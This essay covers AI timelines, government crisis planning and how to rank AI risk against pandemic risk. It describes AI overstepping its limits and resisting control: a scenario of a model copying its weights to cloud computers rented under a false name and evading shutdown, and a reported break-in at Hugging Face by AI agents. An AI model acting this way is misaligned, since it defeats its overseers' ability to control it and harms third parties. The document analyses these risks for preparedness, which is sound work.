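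AI is more predictable than a die, since people can watch its abilities grow. Forecasts have narrowed for some milestones, and the November estimates from the AI Futures Project put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. If they are right, the warning time is between a few months and a year and a half. That is enough time to tighten security at a laboratory, but probably not to train a generation of specialists or negotiate a complicated treaty.

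Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers learned that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it immediately. Some work might reasonably wait, but anyone who proposed waiting would need a schedule showing how long each job takes and when it has to start. Yudkowsky suspects that people who want to put off work on AI safety have no such schedule.

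If you know how long a job takes, you can count back from a forecast to find when to start. The median date in Kokotajlo's March forecast was 2030, so a six-year job should have started in 2024 to have an even chance of being ready in time. To be ready by 2027, the start of his 80% interval, it should have started in 2021. You could still put off a one-year job for a while, but if you have never done it, you may be wrong about how long it takes.

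### Chances that close early

One argument for waiting is that future AI will do the work better. If AI will soon design drugs much faster than people can, a large effort to find drug candidates now may be wasted. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept this argument for many problems, but they give three reasons why some opportunities will be gone before AI can help.

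Early rules can last a long time. Countries are now working out norms for autonomous weapons, and these could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A bad rule could last just as long, so this is also a reason to be careful.

People need years to negotiate treaties or learn a new subject, and AI may not shorten this much. Politicians and chief executives also tend to keep their posts for years, so whoever holds power when the most capable AI arrives will probably have gained it earlier. Voters and shareholders therefore have to choose leaders before they know those leaders will be in charge at that time.

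The United States and China could agree now, while neither knows who will get the most powerful AI first, that the winner will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, but once one of them had won, it would have little reason to sign.

The third opportunity may already be closing. Suppose the deal gives 80% to the winner and 20% to the loser. A country with an even chance of winning gets half on average with or without the deal, but it no longer risks ending up with nothing. A country that thinks it has a 90% chance of winning expects

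0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

with the deal, and 90% without it. It would sign only if it was very afraid of losing. Trump's remark that the United States leads China "by a lot" suggests that he doesn't feel this fear. The two countries would also have to trust each other to keep the promise, which is hard if the winner becomes powerful enough to ignore it.

AI researchers also have influence that they may soon lose. Companies need them, so they could refuse as a group to work for any company that crossed certain lines. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this threat will stop working once AI can do the research itself. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027 or 2028, researchers have little time to organise.

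MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for certainty to trying to buy home insurance when smoke is already coming under the kitchen door. They add that much of the preparation has few downsides if it turns out to be unnecessary. This is true of if-then commitments and of learning about a subject, but not of a long halt to AI development.

### Dividing effort between early and late dates

Ord divided Kokotajlo's March forecast by US presidential term. The forecast gave the AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

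A simple model can turn these chances into a plan. It assumes that each doubling of the effort devoted to a period brings the same extra benefit, so each added person does less good than the one before. If an equal amount is at stake in every period, it is best to divide effort in proportion to the chances. If the work matters more in one period, the model multiplies that period's chance by how much more it matters, then scales the results to add up to 100%. The table shows the result if work for the current term matters twice as much as work for the others.

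| When the AI arrives | Chance | Share of effort if the current term counts double |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 44% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 27% |
| Following term, to January 2037 | 13% | 10% |
| Later | 24% | 19% |

The current term might count double because the world would be least prepared for AI that arrived so soon and would have little time to correct mistakes. Fewer people work on the problem now than probably will later, so each can make more difference. Ord therefore recommends that governments, academics and charities put more effort into preparing for early dates than their probability alone would justify.

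The chances have also changed since March. The AI Futures Project now gives at least a 35% chance that this AI will arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows it down, and the current presidential term runs for a year past the start of 2028. This change alone would move more effort to the first row.

The table may still give too little weight to early dates, because it treats all effort as if people had to use it now. Money for the 2030s can be saved until then, when people will know more about how to spend it, but work for the current term has to happen during that term. The best reason to start preparing for a late date now is that some of the work is slow, or grows more valuable the earlier it begins.

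### Slow projects

Ord once thought it was too late for him to write another book about these risks. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. But he gives only a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years. Even if its arrival would make the book useless, the book's expected value is still 80% of what it would be with no deadline.

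The same calculation can compare a slow project with a quick one that is almost certain to finish in time. If the slow project has an 80% chance of finishing in time, it is better as long as it would do more than 1.25 times as much good if finished (1 ÷ 0.8). With a 50% chance, it would have to do more than twice as much good, and with a 20% chance, more than five times as much. People's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first.

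Some slow projects also grow. Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago, the researcher Allan Dafoe told Ord he was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field.

An organisation that doubles in size every two years will be 32 times as large after ten years. Kokotajlo's March forecast gave a 24% chance that the AI would arrive after January 2037, a little over ten years from now. Even if the organisation achieved nothing when the AI arrived sooner, 24% of 32 is still about eight times its starting size. But Ord chose his examples after they had succeeded. Most new organisations don't double every two years for a decade, and most books change very little.

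Preparation for a late date also has to suit a different world. If the AI arrives in 2035, the United States will have had at least one more president, different companies may lead the industry, and unemployment caused by AI may have changed what voters will accept. Ord thinks American limits on chip exports to China may look like a mistake by then, because they gave China a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to do it. So he prefers plans that don't depend on the people and companies that are powerful today.

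He also advises against telling the public a single year. If many people have heard "2027" and the year passes quietly, they may stop listening to anyone who warned them, even those who had always said a later date was quite likely.

### The case for planning on an early date

Ord suspects that people who already work on AI safety are betting too heavily on early dates. A commenter under his essay agreed with much of it but thought most of these people should still plan for short timelines. The commenter gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. If that event is the deadline, Ord's book would keep only half its value.

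The commenter also argued that effort achieves more if the AI comes soon, because there is more danger to reduce and planners can aim at companies and technologies that already exist. Finally, work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if the AI comes late, but a ten-year project is often of little use if the AI comes early.

This last claim is true of some work. A method for catching an AI that lies about its actions would be just as useful in 2035 if it still worked on the systems then in use. But a campaigner who wins over today's officials by compromising may regret it when those officials have gone, and someone who drops out of university to help for two years may be less useful for the next twenty. Another commenter noted that AI companies also justify building the technology first, and trying to make it safe, by saying it is coming soon. If enough companies reason this way, the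 technology will arrive sooner.

A third commenter doubted that people were preparing properly for early dates. Researchers who study the other problems that advanced AI will cause, such as how to share its benefits, seldom explain how anyone could solve them within two or three years. The commenter thought that if nobody can, the best preparation for an early date may be to delay it.

Ord and the first commenter disagree less than they seem to. Ord is mainly describing how a whole community should divide its work, and a community can prepare for several dates even if each member prepares for only one. For example, an engineer at an AI company can do a lot in the next two years, and will lose much of that influence if AI takes over the research. A first-year student can do little by 2028, and might reasonably choose a long course of study that is useful only if the AI comes late.

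## How can governments prepare without knowing the form?

Governments usually decide what to prepare for by listing possible disasters and ranking them by likelihood and impact. This works well for floods, which happen often enough for engineers to estimate both, but badly for AI, because experts disagree about the likelihood and nobody can list every way a catastrophe might happen. A government can instead work out which abilities would help in most kinds of emergency, and prepare those.

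### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

British officials rank risks in a classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), released on 14 July, is the public version. It covers 95 risks, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which means a 5% to 25% chance.

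Around 2021, Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, told a parliamentary committee that this method missed some of the worst dangers. The assessment excluded emerging risks more than two years away and any scenario less likely than once in 100,000 years. Its impact scale also stopped too early, giving the same top score to every event with more than 1,000 deaths. Each lower step was about five times as deadly as the one before, so an event that killed a million people would have scored 9 if the scale had continued. Hilton objected most to the likelihood limit, because officials had to exclude some risks on the basis of very speculative estimates.

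The official documents have changed, though some critics still describe the two-year horizon and the likelihood limit as current. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), a minister agreed that the main focus was the next five years. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (July 2026) gave a horizon of two to five years. Officials look two years ahead for malicious risks, which change quickly, and five years ahead for the rest. The guide to the 2026 register doesn't mention the once-in-100,000-years limit, and its lowest band covers any likelihood below 0.2%.

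These likelihood bands would not exclude an AI catastrophe. If officials accepted the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median estimate of 0.3% by 2030, they would score the risk 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact. But they might well reject that estimate as too speculative.

AI is missing from the ranking mainly because the government classes it as a chronic risk, one that wears a country down over many years, like climate change and drug-resistant infections. The register ranks acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* assesses 26 chronic risks separately. Officials must also consider how AI could worsen acute risks, for example by automating cyberattacks.

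In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In the Cabinet Office's written reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) noted that AI is listed among the chronic risks and that the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which does include loss of control. The guide published in July still classifies AI as a chronic risk.

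That label suits a gradual loss of human influence, but not an AI takeover that lasts a few days. The label also affects what the government tests. In 2026 officials checked 23 national response capabilities against the reasonable worst-case scenarios, so the check would miss any gap that appears only in an emergency outside those scenarios.

As well as using the ranking, the government prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as power cuts and overcrowded hospitals. It is reviewing its method so that officials consider several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. This would address one fault in its old influenza plan, which relied too heavily on a single scenario.

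### Plans that work in many futures

Analysts have developed methods for "decision making under deep uncertainty". They work out how a plan would do in many possible futures, rather than predicting one future and choosing the best plan for it. They then change the plan to cope with the futures in which it fails, and test it again. The aim is a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many futures even if it isn't the best in any of them.

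In this invented example, a government can afford one of three plans. Each number is the amount of harm a plan would prevent in one of three possible disasters.

| Plan | Pathogen attack | Attack on the power grid | AI that escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine factories | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Spare grid equipment | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Trained crisis team | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Suppose one of these disasters will happen, and there is a 60% chance that it will be a pathogen attack. The factories would then prevent 54 units of harm on average, compared with 40 for the crisis team. But the factories are better on average only if the chance of a pathogen attack is above 44%, so a government that can't tell whether the chance is 20% or 60% doesn't know which plan to prefer on that basis. The crisis team will prevent 40 units whichever disaster happens, while the factories might prevent none. If the disaster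 turns out to be a pathogen attack, though, the crisis team will prevent 50 fewer units than the factories would have.

A plan can also be robust because people can change it later. Hilton praises the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London from tidal floods, because it allows for different rates of sea-level rise. Its engineers monitor the sea level and the state of the defences to decide when to raise walls, improve the existing Thames Barrier or build a new one, so they don't need to know how high the sea will be in 2100. If the sea rises faster than expected, they take these steps sooner. Similarly, the Netherlands adds about 12 million cubic metres of sand to its coast each year and can add more if necessary.

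Sarma and colleagues recommend comparable triggers for AI. They say planners who assume advanced AI is far away should reconsider if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. If METR's trend continues, AI could reach the first trigger soon. Planners may then have only months to act, rather than the decades a flood planner may have. Sarma and colleagues therefore think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

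Preparing for particular dangers can make a country worse at handling others. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 report by a UK House of Lords committee, the cybersecurity professor Tim Watson says that listing specific dangers is useful, but that optimising for them often damages general resilience. Other witnesses blamed the pursuit of efficiency. For example, a hospital that keeps no spare beds saves money in normal years but has no room for extra patients in an emergency.

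### From scenarios to capabilities

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They started with four classes of threat (loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks) and chose three yes-or-no questions for each. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few people have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval.

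Three such questions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of answers, and the researchers looked for a scenario to fit each one. If several fitted, they preferred the more severe. Four classes should therefore give 32 scenarios, although the paper elsewhere gives the total as 28 or 29.

Mengesha and colleagues use this grid because people who list scenarios freely tend to choose whatever is on their minds. American officials once based a national list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. The grid makes the scenarios more varied, but only in the ways its questions cover, and they accept that another team would have produced different ones.

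The next step is to list what a government might need to do. Mengesha and colleagues define a capability as an action on a target, such as cutting off (the action) an AI system that is already in use (the target). They identified 65 capabilities and planned to rate each one in every scenario on five points:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
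- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it?
- **Effectiveness:** is its effect negligible, partial or major?
- **Side effects:** are they low, significant or severe?

They kept the scales coarse because a few raters can produce a reliable rough order more easily than a precise score. The ratings then go through a decision rule, which reflects what a government cares about most. The table lists the five rules the researchers compared.

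| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | it is at least partly effective and its side effects aren't severe |
| Decisive-only | it has a major effect and its side effects aren't severe |
| Do-no-harm | it is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | it is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst-case insurance | it meets the load-bearing rule and the scenario threatens human existence |

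A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes. For example, a capability that passes the no-regret rule in 21 of 28 scenarios scores 75%. Despite its name, the no-regret rule accepts capabilities with significant side effects.

Nobody has to estimate how likely each scenario is, but counting them all equally gives a seizure of power the same weight as a cyberattack, whatever their likelihoods. Adding five more cyberattacks to the list would raise the score of every capability that helps against them. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this, but think explicit probabilities would bring back the predictions they want to avoid.

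### A model that copies itself

One of their examples is an unreleased AI model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect this if it happened today, which agency would take charge, whom it should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. A government can look for gaps in its answers to these questions without knowing how likely the event is.

Suppose an AI model sends out a copy of its weights and rents computers under a false name. Its developer might notice unusual network traffic, and the cloud company might notice a suspicious customer. Unless the government does its own monitoring, it will find out only if one of them reports it. A customer can rent more computers in minutes, but developers have hours or days to report an incident. California generally gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are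 in immediate danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

The official who receives the report must know whom to call. The United Kingdom normally assigns each risk to a lead department, but Mengesha and colleagues found that no body is responsible for working out what the government as a whole would need in an AI emergency. The lead department would have to consult the developer, which knows how the model behaves, and the cloud company, which knows which machines the model is running on. If some of those machines were abroad, the department would also need help from other governments. Officials usually build such contacts only after a crisis has begun, as Mengesha and colleagues say happened in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19.

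Finally, the government would need the power to inspect the cloud company's records and order it to switch off the machines. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make temporary regulations in a serious emergency. But unless lawyers had drafted suitable regulations in advance, they would have to write them while the model was spreading. Even a well-drafted order might not be enforceable at a data centre abroad.

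Raters step through the scenario and judge each capability at the first moment when it is needed, a well-meaning government would know about the need and agree to act, and the government could reach the target. In this case, there is no need to cut anything off until the model escapes. The government then has a reason to act but doesn't know it until the escape is detected. Even after detection, it can't reach the machines without the necessary powers.

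Waiting also makes the cut-off less useful. If the model has moved to a second cloud company, switching off machines at the first achieves less, and switching off both harms more innocent customers. The government might have only a few hours to act. It could arrange a meeting in that time, but it probably couldn't create a new legal power and test a way to use it.

### What the pilot found

So far Mengesha and colleagues have rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities. They did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts, and each capability received at most two ratings. They call the results illustrative and say the ranking is tentative.

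Two kinds of coordination, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios. Cutting off AI systems in use passed it in 32%, the highest share. This is plausible because good coordination helps in most crises but rarely ends one by itself.

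Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking holds up, a government could act before it has agreed on probabilities or on how much risk to accept. But the rules agree partly because of how the researchers defined them. Four of the five require only a partial effect, which favours capabilities that help a little almost everywhere. The fifth, which requires a major effect, produced a clearly different order.

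The pilot also compared what each scenario would require with what a competent government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Health services and cybersecurity agencies already do some of the work needed for the last two, but no agency has experience of shutting down an AI that is trying to avoid being shut down.

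Loss of control was also the most demanding in another way. In some of these scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be

0.90^12 ≈ 0.28, or 28%.

With only three indispensable capabilities, the figure would be 73%. Biological scenarios needed few such capabilities. A government that prepares half of what it needs might therefore get roughly half the benefit against a pathogen, but almost none against an AI that has escaped.

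These results depend on guesses about actions that no government has taken. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, and real ones differ in their powers and skill. The scenarios are also less varied than the grid suggests. The researchers compared them with five possible worlds of 2030 described by the UK government and found that every scenario could occur in at least two. But the scenarios fitted a world of very fast AI progress much better than one of slow progress, in which few of them could happen. A plan based on this list may therefore work for different kinds of fast progress but not for slow progress. The method also can't be used to decide when to fund each capability.

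The most practical recommendations are to name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis, and to check that officials already know the right people at AI companies, cloud providers and allied agencies. Both cost little, and a government could see that they are sensible without a matrix of 65 capabilities. The method would be more valuable if a larger panel used it to choose between expensive capabilities, because ordinary judgement is less reliable for those choices.

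### Resilience or prevention

Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani argued in November 2026 that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. They favour measures that would be useful in any future, including reforms that help institutions adapt.

Yudkowsky and Soares think preparation of this kind is useless against the danger that worries them most. If a superintelligence were trying to defeat humanity, it would plan for the crisis team, the backup communications and the shutdown order. They think no response would work once such a system exists, so all that matters is preventing anyone from building one.

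There is a good case for emphasizing prevention against some routes to catastrophe and resilience against others. Resilience is useful against an AI-assisted pathogen, because disease surveillance, protective equipment and fast vaccine production help whether the pathogen came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an animal. It is also useful against cyberattacks, because a power company that can run its grid by hand can recover from attacks nobody foresaw. Prevention still helps in both cases, but if it fails, resilience can keep the harm from becoming catastrophic.

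Emergency planning is less useful against a slow loss of human influence, because there may be no clear moment to call the crisis team. Institutional reforms suit this risk better, such as laws that keep important decisions with people whom voters can remove. The same may be true when a company or a state gains too much power. In one of the pilot's scenarios, "Winning the AGI Race", no capability was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that their list of capabilities might have a gap, or that an emergency response might not be able to solve the problem.

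For a sudden loss of control, the right approach depends on how capable the AI is. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people found out and the company tightened its security, so a response can work against today's systems, and could work against somewhat stronger ones that made mistakes. Against the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, the case for prevention is much stronger. The pilot gives that case some support, because a response that needs 12 things to go right is fragile even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage any of them.

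The two approaches overlap in practice. To enforce a limit on unmonitored AI chips, governments would have to be able to locate, inspect and shut down large data centres. They would need much the same abilities to stop a model that had copied itself to rented computers. A register of large data centres and a rehearsed shutdown procedure would be useful to both sides. The two sides would still disagree about when to use these tools, because Yudkowsky and Soares want limits before any model has escaped, while Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development. Cowen's worry about government power also applies here, so the power to shut down data centres would need its own limits.

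Broad preparation also leaves less money for any one danger. In the invented example, the crisis team prevented less than half as much harm from a pathogen as the vaccine factories did, because coordination cannot replace a vaccine. Chin deals with this by combining two kinds of measure. Some apply to a whole category of risk, such as checking customers' identities and securing models against theft, which help against many kinds of deliberate misuse. Others block one step on a particular route to harm.

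Governments should usually fund the cheap, broad measures first, because they add a lot of protection. But a second crisis team adds much less than the first, so at some point a government does better to spend more on a few specific dangers. To divide that money between vaccine factories, spare grid equipment and data-centre inspectors, it needs some view of how likely each danger is.

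## Should AI risk rank above or below pandemic risk?

To divide money between AI and pandemics, a government has to know how likely each catastrophe is and how much good more spending would do. An extra million dollars does little good if nobody knows how to reduce the danger, or if others have already paid for the best measures.

### How to compare two dangers

One widely used method is set out in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, judges a problem by three things:

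- **Scale:** how much good it would do to solve the problem. For a catastrophe, this is roughly the probability multiplied by the severity.
- **Solvability:** what share of the problem people would solve if they doubled their effort.
- **Neglectedness:** how little effort people make already, and so how much an extra dollar adds in percentage terms.

In suitable units, the three multiply to give the good that an extra dollar does:

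(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra dollars) = good done ÷ extra dollars

Neglect matters because people usually take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks each doubling of effort probably does about as much good as the last. An extra $1 billion is a 50% increase for a field that has $2 billion and a 5% increase for one that has $20 billion, so it would do about ten times as much good in the smaller field if the two were otherwise alike. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives this factor too much weight. Neglect can also be a sign that a problem is hard to solve. Few scientists try to prevent ageing itself, partly because many think it is too hard.

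The method gives only rough answers. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in choosing one problem over another only when the first scores about 100 times as high. In *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, it guesses that pandemics are somewhat less pressing than advanced AI, but probably not massively so, which makes the ranking close by its own standard.

### Ord's estimates and their critics

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with human ones, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. He got the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance that AI reaches human level by a 20% chance that it then causes one.

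Ord warned that these numbers are only the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The ranges are then about 3% to 30% for AI and 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics. They overlap, so engineered pandemics could be the greater risk even if Ord is right about his margin of error. It is also unclear how much of the AI figure comes from an AI seizing control and how much from misuse or a slow loss of human influence.

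In *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Ord gives too little support for either pandemic figure. Plagues that killed a quarter to half of the people in a region didn't destroy civilisation there, and Thorstad doubts that even one in 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would do so. A reader replied that one should instead imagine 10,000 different natural pandemics, some far deadlier than COVID-19.

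For engineered pandemics, Thorstad points to the Soviet bioweapons programme. It employed 9,000 scientists, but an expert he quotes doubts that it produced anything that would have changed the outcome of a battle. The same reader answered that Ord's estimate runs to the end of the century, by which time biologists will have much better tools. The prospect of better tools is a good reason not to treat past failures as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence that the risk is 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 3,000.

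Another critic of the book split each catastrophe into steps and estimated the chance of each step, given the ones before it. For an engineered pandemic that kills everyone, the critic gave:

- a 1% chance that such a pathogen is biologically possible;
- a 10% chance that people become able to make it this century;
- a 20% chance that someone makes and releases it;
- a 10% chance that public health measures fail in every major country;
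- a 10% chance that no vaccine or treatment comes in time.

Multiplying these gives 1 in 500,000. The same method gave 1 in 2,000 for AI. It assumed a 50% chance that AI surpasses people at essentially everything, and a 10% chance for each of three further conditions: that AI could take over, that it would have a reason to, and that the result would be permanent.

The critic advises against taking these numbers very seriously, and some of them do look too low. If someone had released a pathogen able to kill everyone, quarantine and medicine would probably each be more than 10% likely to fail. If both chances were 50%, the total would rise from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 20,000.

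The critic's estimates are far below Ord's for both risks, but the critic also ranks AI above pandemics. Ord thinks an existential catastrophe is three times as likely from AI as from an engineered pandemic, while by the critic's estimates it is 250 times as likely. Someone who thinks Ord exaggerates both risks has a reason to spend less on each, but may have a stronger reason than Ord to rank AI higher.

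### A break-even example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a pandemic catastrophe this century, and one programme would remove a hundredth of that risk, or 0.03 percentage points. Another programme costs the same and would remove a five-hundredth of the risk from AI. If the two catastrophes would be equally bad, the AI programme is better only if

AI risk ÷ 500 > 0.03 percentage points,

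which means an AI risk above 15%. If the AI programme would also remove a hundredth of its risk, the threshold falls to 3%. Someone who accepts Ord's 10% for AI would choose the pandemic programme in the first case and the AI programme in the second.

One reason an AI programme might achieve less is that its designers don't know what form the danger will take. Suppose it would remove 1/100 of the risk if they had prepared for the right kind of AI, and nothing otherwise. If they have a 20% chance of being right, it would remove an expected 0.20 × 1/100, or 1/500, of the risk. The AI programme is better if AI risk is above 3% divided by their chance of being right. At Ord's estimate of 10%, that chance would have to be above 30%.

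The kind of AI that people worry about has already changed. When Ord wrote his book, the leading candidates for general AI were programs that learned to win games by trial and error. His 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, explains that language models had replaced them. These models had been trained on a vast amount of writing about human values and did not inherently pursue goals. Companies have since turned language models into agents, including the ones that broke into Hugging Face. A safety method designed for the game-playing programs of 2020 might have been of little use for language models or for the agents built from them.

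Not knowing when a catastrophe will come has a similar effect. If the AI programme has only an even chance of finishing in time, the threshold doubles. Stockpiled masks, by contrast, are useful whenever the pandemic comes, as long as they haven't worn out.

Doubt about the probability of an AI catastrophe doesn't necessarily lower AI's rank. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. The average is 15%, so the two programmes in the first case are tied, just as they would be if the risk were known to be 15%. But research into the risk, which would gain nothing for a funder already certain of 15%, is now useful because it could change the funder's choice. If it revealed the true risk beforehand, the funder would pick the AI programme at 25%, removing 0.05 points, and the pandemic programme at 5%, removing 0.03 points. The average is 0.04 points, a third more than either programme achieves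 without the research.

Such research can take a long time. Climate scientists long estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between 1.5 and 4.5°C of warming, and Ord notes that this range barely changed in 40 years. They have since narrowed it to between 2.5 and 4°C, which made him less concerned about extreme warming even though the climate itself had not become less sensitive. Research on AI risk could be just as valuable, but researchers may not have 40 years to do it.

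### What people spend now

According to 80,000 Hours, US biodefence spending grew from about $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026. It also cites a 2024 estimate that the world spends around $130 billion on preventing and limiting outbreaks. AI safety receives much less. The main donors listed in *AI safety funder bulletin* expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. That total counts some grants twice and leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety.

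On these figures, the United States alone spends 15 times as much on biodefence as donors give to AI safety. But most health spending is for ordinary outbreaks. The biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis once estimated that, after adjusting for how relevant each kind of work was, only about $1 billion a year went towards preventing the very worst pandemics. If that is still roughly right, work on the worst pandemics is at least as neglected as AI safety. A fair comparison uses the same definition of pandemic risk throughout, so someone who ranks pandemics by the chance of extinction shouldn't count money for seasonal flu as spending on that risk.

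Private donors already favour AI. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, committed $351 million to AI safety and $65 million to biosecurity in 2025, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, and had so far given more than $150 million to biosecurity. A smaller donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave 86% of its 2025 money to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Because each funder should look for what others have left unfunded, a donor and a finance minister could use the same method and reasonably give their next million to different causes.

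A large budget also doesn't mean that the best measures are already funded. In July 2026 US health agencies said they needed $53.5 billion over three years to prepare for pandemics and other emergencies, including chemical and nuclear ones. They would get $20 billion if funding stayed flat, as CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare* (2026) reports. Agencies have an incentive to ask for a lot, but the president has proposed cutting the lead preparedness agency's budget. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* would give it $3.3 billion, $355 million less than in 2026.

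AI safety may now need people more than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that a new employee would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that if the job isn't filled, the money usually goes unspent. A commenter doubted this and named five organisations that could use more money immediately. The reply was that some of them might spend it usefully, but not well enough to beat other grants. If the post is right, a capable person who joins the field will often do more good than another donor.

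### The case for pandemics

The best argument for putting pandemics first is that preparation pays even if nothing unprecedented ever happens. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth up to

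0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year.

They assume that a pandemic this bad happens about once a century, a 1% chance per year. The measures they list would cost about $30 billion a year, so the measures would have to prevent about a fifth of such pandemics to break even. But the $16 trillion estimate assumed 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed toll is now over 1.2 million. The simulations described earlier also put the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2% to 3%, so the same proportional reduction would be worth two or three times as much. Nobody can make this kind of calculation for AI.

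Many of the measures are also well understood. A reusable rubber respirator typically costs less than $50, filters out about 99% of particles and can last more than ten years in storage. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that a stock large enough for the world's essential workers would cost around $50 billion over 20 years. At the rate in the simulations, there is a 33% to 46% chance that people would need the stock in that time. Vaccine development has also become faster. Ord says that before COVID-19 the fastest vaccine took ten years to develop, but several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within one.

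According to 80,000 Hours, biosecurity experts can name measures that would very probably reduce pandemic risk, while AI safety researchers have several competing approaches and agree on little. In the break-even example, this is a reason to expect the pandemic programme to remove a larger share of its risk.

This argument is weaker for engineered pandemics, which account for nearly all of the pandemic risk in Ord's estimates. The good record for natural pandemics doesn't support his estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered ones.

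### The case for AI

The ranking depends heavily on what counts as severe. In the simulations, respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. The expert panel described earlier gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 800 million people by 2050. That implies at least 16 million expected deaths, or about 700,000 a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the figure would be about 7 million a year. By expected deaths alone, the two risks are similar in size, though the AI figure comes from opinion and the pandemic figure from a model of past outbreaks.

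AI risk ranks above pandemic risk if permanent losses count for much more than temporary ones, because societies have recovered from terrible plagues but might never regain control from an AI that took it. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has less reason to weight permanence so heavily.

Work on AI may also teach people more than work on pandemics. 80,000 Hours points out that a problem few researchers have studied could easily prove more solvable than they think. AI researchers can run experiments on existing models in days, and if a method for detecting deception fails, they can spend the money on something else. The respirator is a better investment than an average AI experiment if neither decision can be revised, but a funder who can repeat what works and abandon what doesn't should value the experiment more highly. Some of the opportunities in AI will also disappear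 if the technology advances quickly, while a government that doesn't buy respirators this year can usually buy them next year.

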